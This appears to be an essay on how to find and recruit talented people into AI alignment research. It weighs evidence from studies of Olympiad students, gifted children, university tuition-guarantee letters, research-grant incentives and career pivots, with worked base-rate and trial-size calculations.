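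They worked out the 90% by dividing the number of people in both groups by the number in either, then subtracting the result from 100%. Among athletes, 82% of those who competed internationally as juniors never did so as seniors, and 72% of international seniors had not done so as juniors. Of every 100 international juniors, then, 18 go on to compete as seniors. Those 18 are 28% of the international seniors, so there are about 64 seniors. The two groups together contain 146 people. About 12% of them (18 out of 146) belonged to both groups, and the other 88% belonged to only one.

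This measure makes any overlap look small. If two groups of 100 had 50 members in common, they would count as 67% different. It also works poorly when the groups differ in size. In one of the review's comparisons, the top 1% of children on cognitive tests and the top 5% of adult earners were 99% different. Even if all of those children had become top earners, the figure would have been 80%, because there are five times as many top earners as gifted children.

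Güllich and colleagues also report that among the very best adults, those who had done best early tended to do slightly worse later. For example, 330 Nobel laureates in physics and chemistry had weaker citation records early on than 1,595 nominees who never won. The world's top three chess players over the past decade were rated 48 points higher at their peak than those ranked fourth to tenth, but had been rated 62 points lower at age 14. The most successful adults had also spent more time on other subjects or sports. Compared with winners of Germany's top national science prize, German Nobel laureates were less likely to have held a scholarship as students, took longer to become professors, and had more experience outside their own discipline.

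### Rare people and large groups

Most top adults can come from outside the early elite even when early performance is an excellent guide. Imagine a million people, of whom the top 1% in youth, 10,000 people, are each 20 times as likely as anyone else to join an adult elite of 1,000. If everyone else has a chance *c*, the expected size of the adult elite is:

10,000 × 20*c* + 990,000 × *c* = 1,190,000*c* = 1,000

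So *c* is about 0.084%, or one in 1,190, and each member of the youth elite has a chance of about 1.7%, or one in 60. About 168 of the 1,000 come from the youth elite, and the other 832 come from the much larger group outside it. The youth elite and the 1,000 together contain 10,832 people, and 98% of them belong to only one of the two groups.

| How many times likelier the youth elite are to succeed | Share of the adult elite they supply | Each one's chance of success | People in only one of the two groups |
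|---|---|---|---|
| No likelier | 1% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 20 times | 17% | 1.7% | 98% |
| 50 times | 34% | 3.4% | 97% |
| 100 times | 50% | 5.0% | 95% |
| Nobody else succeeds | 100% | 10% | 90% |

In the last row, early performance identifies everyone who could succeed, yet the two groups are still 90% different. A 90% difference is therefore not enough to judge a predictor by. For athletes and chess players, the review compared groups of more similar size, so the finding does mean that most of the adult elite were not top performers in youth.

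Güllich and colleagues also acknowledge that, in their sports data, the odds of competing internationally as an adult were about 49 times higher for people who had done so as juniors. As they say, this doesn't conflict with their conclusions, but it does change the advice that follows from them. A national sports body that can train only a few hundred teenagers would find far more future champions per training place among the best juniors than among the rest, and would go wrong only if it permanently excluded everyone else.

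A recruiter for alignment is in a similar position. In the example above, a recruiter with time to approach 600 people could expect to find ten future members of the adult elite if all 600 were in the top 1%, and at most one if they were all outside it. Since the field can't approach a million people, it makes sense to search the top 1% and let everyone else apply. Michigan and Florida could test everyone because the tests took only an hour or a morning of each pupil's time, and because they were looking for something much less rare.

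### Why the best may seem to have started slowly

The base-rate example can't explain why, among top adults, those who did better early do worse later. Several critics attribute this to collider bias, a false or reversed correlation that appears when researchers study only people who have passed a filter.

Suppose that 200 of 1,000 young violinists are outstanding at 14. Of these, 40%, or 80 people, become outstanding adults, compared with 10% of the other 800, which is also 80 people. The violinists who were outstanding at 14 are therefore four times as likely to become outstanding adults. Now suppose that a researcher's records contain only the 280 people who were outstanding at 14, as adults, or both. Everyone in the records who was not outstanding at 14 is an outstanding adult, because the records leave out people who were outstanding at neither age. Only 80 of the 200 early stars are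 outstanding adults, so in this sample a slow start looks like the better route to success.

Michel Nivard made this objection to the review within days. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025) quotes his argument that early and adult performance can be positively related in the population while selection reverses the relationship among the elite. A reader of The Common Reader called the review a textbook example of this problem. *Right-Tail Range Restriction* points out that among professional basketball players, height has little relation to performance, and sometimes a negative one. Short players probably have to be exceptionally skilled to turn professional, so this pattern doesn't imply that coaches should look for short children.

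*Studying the Best Can Mislead* tests the idea with simulations and with records that follow chess players and athletes over time. Selection alone could make a helpful early trait look useless or even harmful among the best adults. The size of the effect depended heavily on who remained in the sample and how narrowly the researchers defined the elite.

In their article, Güllich and colleagues had answered two related objections, that top performers differ too little from one another for any correlation to show up and that extreme scores tend to be followed by less extreme ones. They replied that neither effect could produce a negative relationship between early and adult performance, or make the same kind of practice look helpful for juniors and harmful for world-class adults. That is a fair reply, but collider bias can produce both patterns.

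The critics' explanation requires early performance to have some influence on who ends up in the sample. That is plausible for Nobel nominees, whom colleagues may nominate either for a long and distinguished record or for one late discovery. It is less obvious for the world's ten best chess players, who are selected by their adult ratings alone. Selecting people purely on adult results would normally weaken the link with early results without reversing it, although early results may also have influenced who kept playing. But the chess comparison involves only 24 players, so chance could easily explain its result.

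Whichever explanation is right, a recruiter is deciding whom to approach from a much wider range of people than Nobel laureates, and across that range early performance strongly predicts success. The finding about breadth is more interesting for alignment, since a physicist or biologist who changes field would bring experience of another discipline. But studying only scientists who reached the top could produce that pattern too, because someone who spent years on something else and still got there must have been very good in other ways.

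### From contest problems to research

None of this evidence is about careers in alignment research, and contest problems differ from research problems. Agarwal and Gaule point out that contestants know each problem has a solution, have very little time, and are not allowed to read the literature or ask a colleague. Researchers also have to form concepts and think of hypotheses worth testing. Some people do excellent mathematics without ever having liked contests or been good at them.

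Olympiad performance predicts success in mathematical research despite these differences, so the contest must measure something more general than speed at solving puzzles. But research mathematicians can usually agree on whether a proof is correct, while someone working on how to get an AI system to report what it knows must first decide what it would mean for the system to know something. For this reason, Yudkowsky doubted that brilliance in mathematics would carry over to alignment research.

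The study of gifted children is some evidence against his view. The same exam at 13 identified people who later did unusually well as executives, lawyers and writers, jobs in which few problems come with a known solution. Reasoning ability therefore seems useful in many kinds of messy work. However, lawyers find out who won the case and executives see the accounts, while an alignment theorist may have to wait longer for feedback. Success in these careers also doesn't show whether a gifted person would notice a flaw in a plan that everyone else had accepted.

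The French organiser who invited Olympiad medallists to a symposium on alignment had little success, but he was testing their interest as much as their ability. The weak link at MATS between coding scores and mentors' ratings is more useful to a recruiter, but it doesn't show that coding ability is irrelevant. Fellows admitted with poor scores probably had other strengths, which may have weakened the link. To measure how useful the test is, MATS would have to admit some low-scoring applicants at random, or find out what rejected applicants went on to do.

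Contest results may also become less useful as AI takes over more well-defined work and employers look for people who can choose good problems, because Olympiad contestants are given their problems.

A recruiter can partly address this by using early results only to decide whom to approach, then giving those people a short project on an open question. Suppose 10% of 200 medallists could do good alignment research, and the project passes 70% of those who could and 10% of those who could not. It would pass 14 capable people and 18 others, so 44% of those who passed would be capable. If only 1% of the 200 could do the work, the same project would pass one or two capable people and about 20 others, so about 7% of those who passed would be capable. The project is far more useful when the recruiter already has good reason to expect talent in the group, even though it is equally accurate in both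 cases.

A contest medal is also rarely the best evidence available about older candidates. A 30-year-old postdoc with a medal won it at least ten years ago and has since written a thesis and several papers, which show how they choose a question and what they do when their first approach fails.

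## Whether people who are sought out stay and do good work

A recruiter who finds a talented student or postdoc still has to interest them in a new subject, and gains little if they give up after a month. The closest experiment to this offered gifted teenagers a free mathematics course. Agarwal and Gaule (2026), in *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, asked Olympiad organisations in 44 countries to nominate their best students, who typically ranked in the top 20 nationally. They then randomly split 620 of the nominees into two equal groups.

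One group got places on an 18-week online course in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting, taught by the American company Art of Problem Solving. The course took four or five hours a week, including a 90-minute live class and graded homework. The other group got the course's e-book and a study plan, so the trial measured what teachers and deadlines add for students who already have good materials. About 20 weeks after the start, everyone could take an exam, with $500 prizes for the top third.

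Students with a place on the course scored 0.16 standard deviations (SD) higher on average. If scores followed a normal distribution, this would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Thirty-nine of the 620 students later competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad. On its combinatorics problems, those from the course group scored 2.8 points more than the others, who averaged about six points. They did no better on other topics. The size of the combinatorics gain is very uncertain because so few students competed.

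These students all already knew the subject, and had taken part in contests for almost five years on average. After a small pilot, Agarwal and Gaule also required them to attend two three-hour workshops and pass a test before the random draw, and turned away those who hardly took part. The organisers had sought these students out, but the students also had to volunteer.

Responses to the first invitation varied widely. In Pakistan, 87% of the students in an extended national training group were interested, while take-up in Brazil was about 15%. The Pakistani invitation came through the university that selects and trains the national team, and the Brazilian one through a contest for public schools. The Pakistani students may have been keener because they were already in training. But students probably also respond better to an invitation from someone who already teaches them than to one from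 a stranger, so it may help alignment recruiters to go through doctoral supervisors.

### What the course did for students who used it

Roughly half of the students with a place did a week's work or less, and only about 15% stayed active for the whole course. The 0.16 is therefore an average that includes many students who barely started. Comparing finishers with dropouts would not show how much the course helped the finishers, because students with better entry scores kept going longer and would probably have done better in the exam anyway.

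Agarwal and Gaule instead used instrumental variables, a method that here relies on the random draw. The draw decided who could take the course but had nothing to do with anyone's ability or enthusiasm. Together, 100 students with a place do about 105 months of work on the course, and their exam scores add up to about 16.5 SD more than those of 100 students without one. If having a place raised scores only through this work, each month of work raised them by 16.5 / 105, or about 0.16 SD. Over the whole course of a little more than four months, that comes to about 0.66 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 75th.

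This last step assumes that the fourth month of the course helped as much as the first. It also leaves open what the dropouts would have gained by finishing, since some may have left because they were no longer learning much.

About 40% of the students skipped the exam, and Agarwal and Gaule gave them a score of zero. The effect of being offered a place remained statistically significant when they instead gave absentees the median score of the comparison group. It fell just short of significance when they assumed, implausibly, that absentees would have beaten three quarters of that group.

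### Who kept going

Agarwal and Gaule found that entry test scores, age, sex, family background, English and contest experience together explained only about 9% of the variation in how long students stayed active. Other things being equal, students who scored one standard deviation higher on the entry test stayed active for about six more days, and girls stayed active for about two weeks less than boys. The other traits made no clear difference.

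The estimated gain from the course was 0.27 SD for students in capital cities and 0.05 SD for those elsewhere. It was also larger in countries with a strong Olympiad record. Chance could explain both differences, but they run against Agarwal and Gaule's expectation that the course would help most where teaching was scarcest. Medallists from poorer countries seemed worth approaching because they may have lacked opportunities, but free online teaching may not make up for having no coach or friends working on the same problems.

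Since persistence is so hard to predict, Agarwal and Gaule suggest giving many people a start and then investing more in those who keep going. Suppose an alignment programme gives 100 people a mentor for 18 weeks, which takes 1,800 mentor-weeks. If half do almost nothing in the first two weeks and the programme then ends their places, it uses 1,000 mentor-weeks and can offer the other 800 to new people. This would sometimes be unfair to people who had exams or a sick child during those two weeks, but it would rely less on predictions made before anyone has started.

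Most of these students stopped working despite their ability, free teaching and the chance of a cash prize. Defenders of self-selection could cite this as support, but the students who dropped out had also volunteered, attended workshops and passed a test. Signing up was evidently a poor predictor of continuing, which is a problem for fellowships that choose among applicants as well as for recruiters who approach people.

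### A promise of money and a brochure

Two large experiments with American high school students show how much the way people are approached matters. Michigan's compulsory college entrance test identified many able poor students, but few more of them went to four-year colleges as a result. The University of Michigan later used the same test records to choose which students to write to.

Dynarski, Libassi and colleagues (2021), in *Closing the Gap*, identified about 2,000 high-scoring students from low-income families in each of two school years. At half of the students' schools, the University of Michigan sent them a personal letter that encouraged them to apply and promised four years of free tuition if they were admitted. It also wrote to their parents and head teachers. The letters raised the share who applied from 26% to 68%, and the share who enrolled at a highly selective college from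 12% to 27%. All of the increase in enrolment was at Michigan, which gained about one student for every seven students sent the letter.

The university gave up almost nothing, because students this poor nearly always got free tuition anyway. With the letter, they knew this before they applied. Normally they found out only after applying, being admitted and filling in financial forms, which they then had to fill in again each year.

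The College Board, which runs the SAT, tried a cheaper approach on a far larger scale. It sent low- and middle-income students brochures or emails with a personal list of 12 suitable colleges and advice on how to apply. Some also got text reminders or could apply to certain colleges for free. *A national-level informational experiment to promote enrollment in selective colleges* (Gurantz, Howell and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial of about 785,000 students that compared those who received these materials with those who did not. The estimated effect on attendance at four-year colleges was 0.0 percentage points, and the trial ruled out a rise of more than 0.4 points. About a third of the students who received the materials had looked at the web pages made for them, so the lack of effect was not just due to students failing to notice the campaign.

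An earlier trial with about 18,000 students found that similar information helped. Gurantz told Higher Ed Dive that a very large campaign may need more personalisation, but a later experiment in Michigan suggests that a personal letter is not enough by itself. In *The Power of Certainty*, Burland, Dynarski and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned 477 schools, with 1,796 suitable students, to three groups. Two groups got letters from the university's president that differed by one paragraph. One letter guaranteed free tuition to those admitted, while the other described an existing free-tuition scheme that required a check of the family's finances after admission.

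| What students received | Applied | Enrolled |
|---|---|---|
| Usual recruitment material | 35% | 17% |
| Letter describing the existing scheme | 43% | No detectable change |
| Letter guaranteeing free tuition | 63% | 26% |

Both letters praised the student and encouraged them to apply, so the guarantee must account for most of the difference. An alignment organisation could promise a mathematician a year's salary and a named mentor if they pass a short trial project, with no further applications. Marius Hobbhahn has described how a personal grant ended his worries about money, which suggests that this kind of certainty matters to adults too. However, each promise of a mentor would use up scarce mentoring time, whereas Michigan mostly promised money it was going to spend anyway.

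Recruiters should also expect far fewer people to say yes than in Michigan. The students there had to choose a college that year, and the letter offered them the best public university in their state. A postdoc who gets a letter about alignment can continue with their current research.

### How the persuaded students did

People who come only because of a generous offer might be less able or less committed than those who would have come without it. In *Degrees of Mobility*, Burland, Delaney and colleagues (2026) followed the students from the first Michigan experiment for six years and found little sign of this. The letters had more than doubled applications, but the university admitted applicants from both groups of schools at similar rates (46% overall).

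Because the letters went to schools at random, Burland and colleagues could also estimate the characteristics of the students who came only because of the offer. Their average SAT score was 1267, compared with 1288 for those who would have come anyway and 1246 for those who stayed away despite the offer. They were much more likely to attend a rural school than those who would have come anyway (58% against 32%), and they lived further from the campus. So distance and uncertainty seem to have held them back more than lack of ability.

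Most of the students whom the offer drew to the main campus also stayed. By the second year, roughly one in 15 of them had transferred away from the university. Within six years, the offer had raised the share of all students with a degree from a highly selective college from 14% to 26%. It did not change the share with a degree from any college, which was 63% in both groups, because most of those it attracted would otherwise have graduated from a less selective college.

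The first report had estimated that a quarter of the extra students would otherwise not have gone to college. This effect disappeared after colleges corrected their enrolment records. The offer had redirected capable people, as recruitment into alignment mostly would, so a full account of the benefits has to subtract what they would have achieved elsewhere.

The offer also worked best on people who were already interested. More than half of the students it attracted had sent their test scores to the University of Michigan before hearing about it, compared with 36% of those who turned it down. Similarly, a recruiter might start with scientists who have signed an open letter about AI or attended a talk on it but never applied for anything.

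### What it takes to move an established scientist

Scientists have more to give up than students choosing a college, because they have spent years becoming good at something. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes offers grants for work on a topic it wants more people to study. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, used these offers to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, and found that even a move to a marginally different topic required a substantial amount. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), a blog post that reproduces the abstract of an earlier draft, gives a figure of an extra $1 million a year, or a fourfold increase in funds, for a change of direction that Myers called qualitatively small.

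Whether scientists applied for NIH funding depended much more on how close the topic was to their earlier work than on how much money the NIH offered. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), scientists whose earlier work was in the top 1% for similarity to the new topic were especially likely to apply. Being in the top 1% had about 100 times as large an effect as being at the 80th percentile.

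If alignment researchers are like this, a general call for physicists will mainly attract the few whose work already resembles the problems on offer. A recruiter would do better to start with a problem and look for people whose methods fit it. *Math for AI safety* applies the same idea to researchers, advising mathematicians to choose a problem whose language they already know.

The $1 million would be a poor guide to the cost of recruiting a mathematician. It is research money that scientists had to compete for, and in medicine such money pays for laboratories and staff. Mathematicians need little equipment, so they have less to rebuild when they change topic. Mathematicians who see AI doing the work they trained for may also have less reason to stay on their current topic than the scientists Myers studied.

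Myers also found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants were more productive. Their higher output may have more than made up for the extra cost of getting them to change direction. So a funder that names a topic does not necessarily end up with people who could not get money for their own ideas.

Hill and colleagues found in a 2025 study in *Nature* that the further a piece of research is from a scientist's earlier work, the less impact it tends to have. They called this the "pivot penalty" and found some support for the explanation that researchers who move leave behind expertise, a reputation and people who know their work. In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), the reviewer praises the data but says the research did not explore the benefits of pivoting enough, and suggests other explanations for the penalty,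 such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer.

Impact on other researchers is also an imperfect measure of what alignment needs. A topologist's first paper on AI may get few citations because topologists don't read about AI and AI researchers have never heard of the author. The paper could still contain an idea nobody in the field would have had. But the penalty suggests that recruiters should expect a slow start, and a newcomer on a one-year contract may have to look for another job before their work is good enough to judge.

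### Changing subject before a career begins

The penalty is smaller for people who move early. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026), in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, studied all 171,347 applications for doctoral places at a large American university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant wanted to study a different subject from their last degree. These moves ranged from small ones, such as biology to cell biology, to much larger ones, such as physics to sociology, so Xiang and colleagues measured the distance between subjects by how much the text of research papers in each differed.

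An applicant who made an average move to another subject was 0.80 percentage points less likely to be admitted than a similar applicant who stayed in the same subject. The university admitted 15.0% of applicants overall, so this was a relative drop of 5.3%. Among those who enrolled, people who had moved were also slower to finish. At any point in the course, they graduated at a rate 10.7% lower than other students.

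But once they had enrolled, people who had changed subject published about as much as the others, received about as many citations, and were about as likely to be in the top fifth of their year on either measure. Xiang and colleagues found no reliable evidence that newcomers from other subjects had more failures but also more great successes, a pattern one might hope to see among physicists who move into alignment.

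All of these people chose to move, and an admissions committee then chose among them, so someone who had to be persuaded to move could do worse. The committee may also have rejected weaker movers more often, which would make those it admitted look better. Still, the results give no reason to think that a new doctoral student from physics would do worse research than one from computer science, provided the physics student has funding for an extra term or two.

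The university's treatment of applicants also suggests an easy way to help people move. The admission penalty seemed to be about three quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who published in the new subject. This difference was not statistically significant on the main measure of distance, though it was on two others. Alignment employers rely heavily on recommendations from people they know, so if an outsider spent a month on a project with an alignment researcher, the reference could help them as much as what they learned.

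### Summer programmes and books for gifted teenagers

People in the alignment field have also approached teenagers. SPARC in the United States and ESPR in Europe are summer programmes for students who are good at mathematics, and the Atlas Fellowship looked for talented young people. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* reports a 2023 survey in which seven of 329 respondents named ESPR among the four main influences on their careers, and six named Atlas.

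These figures show that some former students entered the field or came close to it, but not what share did. The seven people ESPR influenced would be 7% of 100 students but less than 1% of 1,000. The survey also missed some people in the field, so the true number could be higher. Some of those who named ESPR would probably have entered the field without it. Neel Nanda, for example, says he absorbed ideas there about ambition and clear thinking, but he already knew LessWrong and effective altruism.

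A randomised trial of similar programmes shows that a summer can change what teenagers go on to do. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation* describes a study of 2,084 American students from groups underrepresented in science. According to *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, those offered a place on a summer programme at an elite technical university were more likely to graduate from an elite college and to take a degree in science or technology. But getting students to take such degrees is a much broader goal than getting them into one small field. A chemistry degree counted as a success in this trial, but would not for a programme meant to produce alignment researchers.

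ESPR or SPARC would find it hard to run a useful trial, because so few of their students would enter alignment in any case. Suppose a share *a* of students enter the field without a programme and a share *b* enter with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, each group in the trial needs about this many people:

7.84 × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

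To detect a programme that doubled the share of students who enter the field from 2% to 4%, a trial would need about 1,140 students in each group. A camp that took 40 students a summer would need more than 28 years to teach that many. If we held the lack of such a trial against these programmes, we would reject even one that doubled the number of entrants.

People in the field have also given books to Olympiad students. A book requires even less of a reader than the College Board's brochures did, and most copies probably have no effect on anyone's career, but at $20 a copy this might not matter. If books brought in one extra researcher for every 1,000 readers, they would cost $20,000 per researcher, much less than the field seems to spend now. Even the trial with 785,000 students could not have ruled out an effect that small (0.1 percentage points). The brochures' failure is therefore a good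 reason not to expect books to change many people's plans, but it doesn't show that books are a waste of money.

Expensive invitations may work differently. The video presenter Aric Floyd attended Icecone, a 2022 workshop on AI risk. He told Asya Bergal that the resources spent on each person were "kind of absurd", which he took as a sign that the organisers really thought he should work on the problem. Afterwards he felt he should do something about AI with his life, but he was less convinced by theoretical alignment work. His video career came partly from another programme, the Atlas Fellowship, where he met the person who later hired him while he was teaching there.

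Rachel Weinberg also stayed in the field without becoming a researcher. She took a semester off university to study AI safety, decided that research did not interest her, and later founded The Curve, a conference on AI. A programme that counted only alignment researchers would list both of them as failures. That would be a mistake if the field is as short of organisers and communicators as some of its employers say. But their stories show that it is much easier to persuade someone that the problem matters than to turn them into a researcher.

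### Approaches to academics and people with jobs

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Vael Gates each held conversations with academics about the risks of advanced AI. Such a conversation resembles the Michigan letter without the guarantee. It may get someone interested, but they still have to find a problem, a mentor and a salary themselves. Academics have also heard far more about AI since then, so their 2022 reactions are a poor guide to how they would respond today. A fairer test would be to talk to a group of academics and offer a random half a funded trial project.

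Since 2025 the Alignment Project, run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, has sought out mathematicians, economists and others and offered them grants to work on alignment problems. The NIH similarly offered grants for topics it had chosen, so Myers's results suggest that the project will mostly attract people whose work is already close to alignment. One advantage of a grant over a job is that researchers can often stay at their university, among colleagues who know them, and return to their old subject if the new one goes badly.

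So it matters what they do when the money runs out. An economist who writes two papers on AI oversight during the grant and then goes back to auctions has contributed something, but much less than one who moves to alignment permanently. The institute could compare how many researchers who narrowly won a grant and how many who narrowly missed one are working on alignment three years after the grants end.

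Part-time courses such as BlueDot's let people try the subject without leaving their jobs. The Olympiad trial suggests that the number of sign-ups is a poor measure of how well these courses work. The careers of those who finish are also a misleading measure, because people who keep up with a course after a full day's work are probably the most determined. The same problem affects the job figures that MATS reports for its fellows.

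Even BlueDot would struggle to measure its effect on careers directly. Nearly 1,000 of its 7,000 students have entered the field, and 80,000 Hours estimates that about 100 of them did so because of its courses. If so, the courses raised the share who entered from about 12.9% to 14.3%. An extra 100 researchers would be a large gain for such a small field, but by the formula above, a trial would need about 9,000 people in each group to detect an increase of that size, which is more than BlueDot has ever taught.

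Programmes could instead measure earlier steps that more people take, such as completing a trial project or applying for a fellowship. The Michigan researchers needed only about 4,000 students to see a very clear effect on applications. But getting more people to take an early step doesn't always get more people to take the next one. The letter that only encouraged students to apply raised applications by eight percentage points without detectably increasing enrolment.
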